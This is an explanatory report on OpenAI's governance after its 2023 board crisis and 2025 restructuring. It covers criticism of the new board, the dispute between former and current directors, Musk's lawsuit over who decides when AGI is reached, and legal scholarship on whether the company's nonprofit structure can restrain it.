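Microsoft became a shareholder through the restructuring of 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company, counting convertible interests as shares. Without the dilution from recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%.

On the structure page, OpenAI gives the same 27% for Microsoft, 26% for the Foundation and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. All hold the same "traditional stock", with no cap on returns. Microsoft therefore owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation, the charity that controls it. The percentages date from the closing of the restructuring and were still on the page in November 2026, although any shares OpenAI had issued in the meantime would have reduced them.

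## How experts, critics and litigants read the new board

After journalists noticed the change to Microsoft's label, commentators wrote mostly about the governance the structure page described and paid little attention to its wording. Most accepted that a charity's directors controlled the company and would decide when it had reached AGI, but doubted the new directors would use those powers well.

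### Three directors and no AI specialist

The first criticism came on 28 November 2023, a day before OpenAI made Altman's return official. In Fortune's *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, MacLellan (2023) reported that board experts found the trio of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo underwhelming for three reasons.

Critics said the new board lacked diversity and expertise. It was all white, like the old board, and without Toner and McCauley it was all male too. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the firm RSR Partners, expected Summers and Taylor to bring "a sense of order" but wanted directors who understood AI. Patricia Lenkov, who runs the recruitment firm Agility Executive Search, also wanted experience in law, cybersecurity and governance, and knowledge of other parts of the world. She thought the board was too small, because three people offer few competing views and can easily slip into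 groupthink.

OpenAI's later appointments addressed much of the criticism. The three directors who joined with Altman in March 2024 were all women, and the directors appointed that year brought expertise in law, cybersecurity and AI.

The three weaknesses did not include a lack of independence from Altman. Lenkov even advised the directors to "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman" so that employees could get back to work. That might be good advice for an ordinary company after a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, but OpenAI's directors were about to oversee a review of why their predecessors had fired him. Lau wanted the board to get clear answers from Altman about his plans and policies, and thought he should start treating the directors as a "true partner".

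### The former directors and their successors

After leaving the board, Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work.

Toner and McCauley made a fuller case in The Economist in May 2024. Kachwala reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) that they stood by Altman's dismissal because the board had a duty to provide independent oversight and protect the mission. They thought later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, were a bad sign for self-governance. They also accused Altman of creating "a toxic culture of lying", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024). In an interview, Toner said that Altman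 had lied to the board several times and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They cited the WilmerHale review of 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews, which found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

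The reply leaves much of the accusation unanswered. Toner had already said that the old board was not trying to slow development. The complaint was about what Altman told the directors, and the review's reported list of excluded causes does not include that. The history of ChatGPT may explain why nobody thought to alert the board, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody did. The new directors' good experience of Altman is relevant, but it comes from the months after a board had fired him for a lack of candour, when he may have been more careful.

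Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, doubted that the reply was written in good faith. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he also defended the old directors' motives, noting that they had given up their seats rather than let the company dissolve.

The two sides agreed that AI needs effective regulation. Toner and McCauley went further, arguing that AI companies should not be left to govern themselves.

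### Musk's argument about the AGI decision

Elon Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, accused them of breaking a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would develop AGI as a charity and share its technology openly. His argument about the new board had five steps:

1. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI's directors can deny Microsoft the most advanced systems.
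2. In November 2023, Altman and Brockman used Microsoft's leverage to force out most of the directors. Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion, and OpenAI depended on its computers.
3. Altman hand-picked the new directors, and Microsoft approved them.
4. The new directors lacked the knowledge of AI and AI policy that OpenAI had deliberately sought for the old board. Taylor came from business, and Summers was an economist.
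5. The new board therefore could not judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. It would keep putting off the decision, to Microsoft's benefit.

Musk asked the court to make the decision itself and declare that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI. His main evidence was a paper in which Microsoft researchers called the model an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI, though the qualifier "yet still incomplete" weakens his case.

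The claim that Altman hand-picked the directors is also weak as Musk presented it. He made it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not know first-hand. The claim could apply to only two of the three directors, since D'Angelo had been on the board that fired Altman. The employees' letter of 20 November gives it some indirect support. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that the employees asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former director who had left that July. This shows that people who wanted Altman back favoured Taylor, but not that Altman chose him. As for Microsoft's approval, the CMA found only that Altman had consulted the company.

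Musk's criticism of the board's expertise was stronger. Lau had made the same criticism, and the board still had the same three members when Musk sued. But much of the old board's technical knowledge had come from OpenAI's own employees, especially Sutskever, and directors who lack such knowledge can take advice.

Expertise does not guarantee independence, since an AI researcher might be loyal to Altman. Kolter's appointment therefore addressed Musk's complaint about the board's expertise but not his complaint about who chose its members. Expertise may also have mattered less than Musk assumed. If OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft contained the reported profit threshold, part of the test for AGI was financial.

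### How the complaint used the page

In his complaint, Musk quoted the AGI clause from "OpenAI's website", without naming the structure page. The wording matches what journalists had copied from that page in November, so it almost certainly came from there. The complaint is therefore good evidence that the clause survived the change of directors, although Musk did not say when anyone had checked the website. The page is not among the complaint's three exhibits, which are OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, emails from 2015 and the announcement of its launch.

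Musk relied on the clause as an accurate statement of the board's power, since his argument works only if the directors actually make the decision. He did not accuse OpenAI of rewriting the page. He paid less attention to the wording about Microsoft, which he still called a "49% shareholder" almost three months after OpenAI removed "minority owner" from the diagram. He also accused OpenAI of letting Microsoft occupy a board seat, although elsewhere in the complaint he correctly described it as an observer seat.

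### What OpenAI answered and what the court decided

OpenAI first replied on 6 March 2024, in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request for a judge to manage the case closely. OpenAI called the Founding Agreement a "fiction" and denied that its technology was AGI. It did not address the claim about hand-picked directors, but this was not a concession because the filing was mainly about procedure.

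Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the agreement "make-believe", Local News Matters reported. Musk withdrew the suit the day before the hearing but kept the right to sue again, which he did in federal court later in 2024. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), he alleged that Altman had used OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing power "to seize control of its Board". The defendants included Dee Templeton, formerly Microsoft's board observer.

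OpenAI (2025) answered an earlier version of that complaint in April 2025. It confirmed that the capped-profit company was subject to the Nonprofit board's control. Musk had also alleged that the licence left the AGI decision to the board, that the board had not found that AGI had been reached, and that Microsoft therefore had "unfettered access" to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI denied the allegation and stated only that it had licensed its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft in January 2023. The denial seems to conflict with the structure page, where OpenAI had written that the board decides, but it covered several claims at once, and OpenAI may have objected only to the one about access.

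The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

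The outcome is therefore not evidence of whether Altman chose the new directors or whether they could judge AGI independently. Musk had three years to sue, so his 2024 suit could be late only if that period began by 2021, and the new board did not exist until 2023. Musk said he would appeal, the Miami Herald reported. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact and there was substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

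By then, the argument about the board mattered much less in practice. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to have an expert panel verify any declaration of AGI, so the directors would no longer have the final say.

### Could the same structure still restrain the company?

Legal scholars asked more broadly whether OpenAI's formal structure could restrain a company whose employees and investors stood to profit from its growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, is pessimistic. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies gradually give up social commitments. In their account, directors fear that a bidder who promises higher profits will take over the company, so they pursue those profits themselves. The usual remedy is to move power from shareholders to the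 board.

OpenAI had done this, but the chapter argues that it had guarded against the wrong people. Its employees supplied skilled work and Microsoft supplied computing power, neither of which OpenAI could easily replace, and both groups had a share in future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor can sell shares or complain, but these groups could stop the company from operating.

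The firing fits this account well. Investors who had planned to buy employees' shares began to pull out, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. The board reversed its decision within days, although the rules still let it remove Altman. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

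The chapter acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. Employees may have supported Altman because they trusted him or thought the board had acted badly, as well as for the money. The safety committee's two requests for a delay suggest that OpenAI's formal safeguards still had some effect under the new directors, but a delay tests those safeguards much less than removing a chief executive whom almost the whole staff supports would.

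The chapter considers tying employees' pay to safety, but points out that someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from its mission would be a poor choice to do so. It also expresses doubt that a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI adopted later that year, would have prevented the drift.

Law professors Fan and Nguyen compared OpenAI with its competitors Anthropic and xAI. In a typical start-up, investors take seats on the board and help decide whether to replace the chief executive. The AI companies departed from that model to protect a public mission, and Fan and Nguyen ask whether the companies neglected ordinary good governance as a result. OpenAI's old board is a plausible example, since it had left three seats empty in the months before the crisis.

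One proposed law would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, which OpenAI had already set up voluntarily. A legal requirement would stop later directors from abolishing the committee, but it would not remove the pressure from employees and suppliers that the Harvard Law Review chapter describes. The chapter concludes that society should not rely on companies' private arrangements if AI is seriously dangerous.

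### The documents behind the page

The structure page could not settle these disputes because it only described the rules. The binding rules were in other documents, such as the Nonprofit's bylaws, the capped-profit company's operating agreement and the contracts with Microsoft. The table shows what this meant for someone reading the page between the crisis and the October 2025 restructuring.

| Question | Answer on the page, as far as quotations show | Where to look for a full answer |
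|---|---|---|
| Who controls the for-profit company? | The Nonprofit's board | The operating agreement |
| When does Microsoft's licence stop applying? | When the board decides that AGI exists | The contracts with Microsoft |
| How do directors gain and lose their seats? | None | The bylaws |
| When must a director with a conflict of interest step aside? | None | The conflict-of-interest policy |
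| Who proposed Taylor and Summers? | None | Emails or testimony |

From its founding, OpenAI stated in its US tax filings that anyone could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them in December 2023, the month after the crisis, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*.

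Musk used WIRED's report in his complaint. He argued that the documents could show whether OpenAI had altered its governance to please Microsoft, and whether the board could control Altman's conflicts of interest. As an example, he cited a 2019 letter of intent for OpenAI to buy $51 million of chips from a start-up in which Altman had invested.

In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI wrote that the Nonprofit "remains the governing body for all of OpenAI" and that its related companies were legally bound to pursue its mission, which closely resembles the wording on the page. The return is a useful check on the page because a statement to the tax authorities carries more legal weight than one on a website. The check is limited, though, because the return is still OpenAI's summary of rules that readers could not see.

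Regulators could demand more than journalists could. In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) urged California's attorney general to investigate whether to seek the Nonprofit's dissolution. The state instead negotiated the conditions of the 2025 restructuring. Those conditions publicly set out some of the new rules more firmly than the page did, but did not explain how Taylor and Summers joined the board in 2023.
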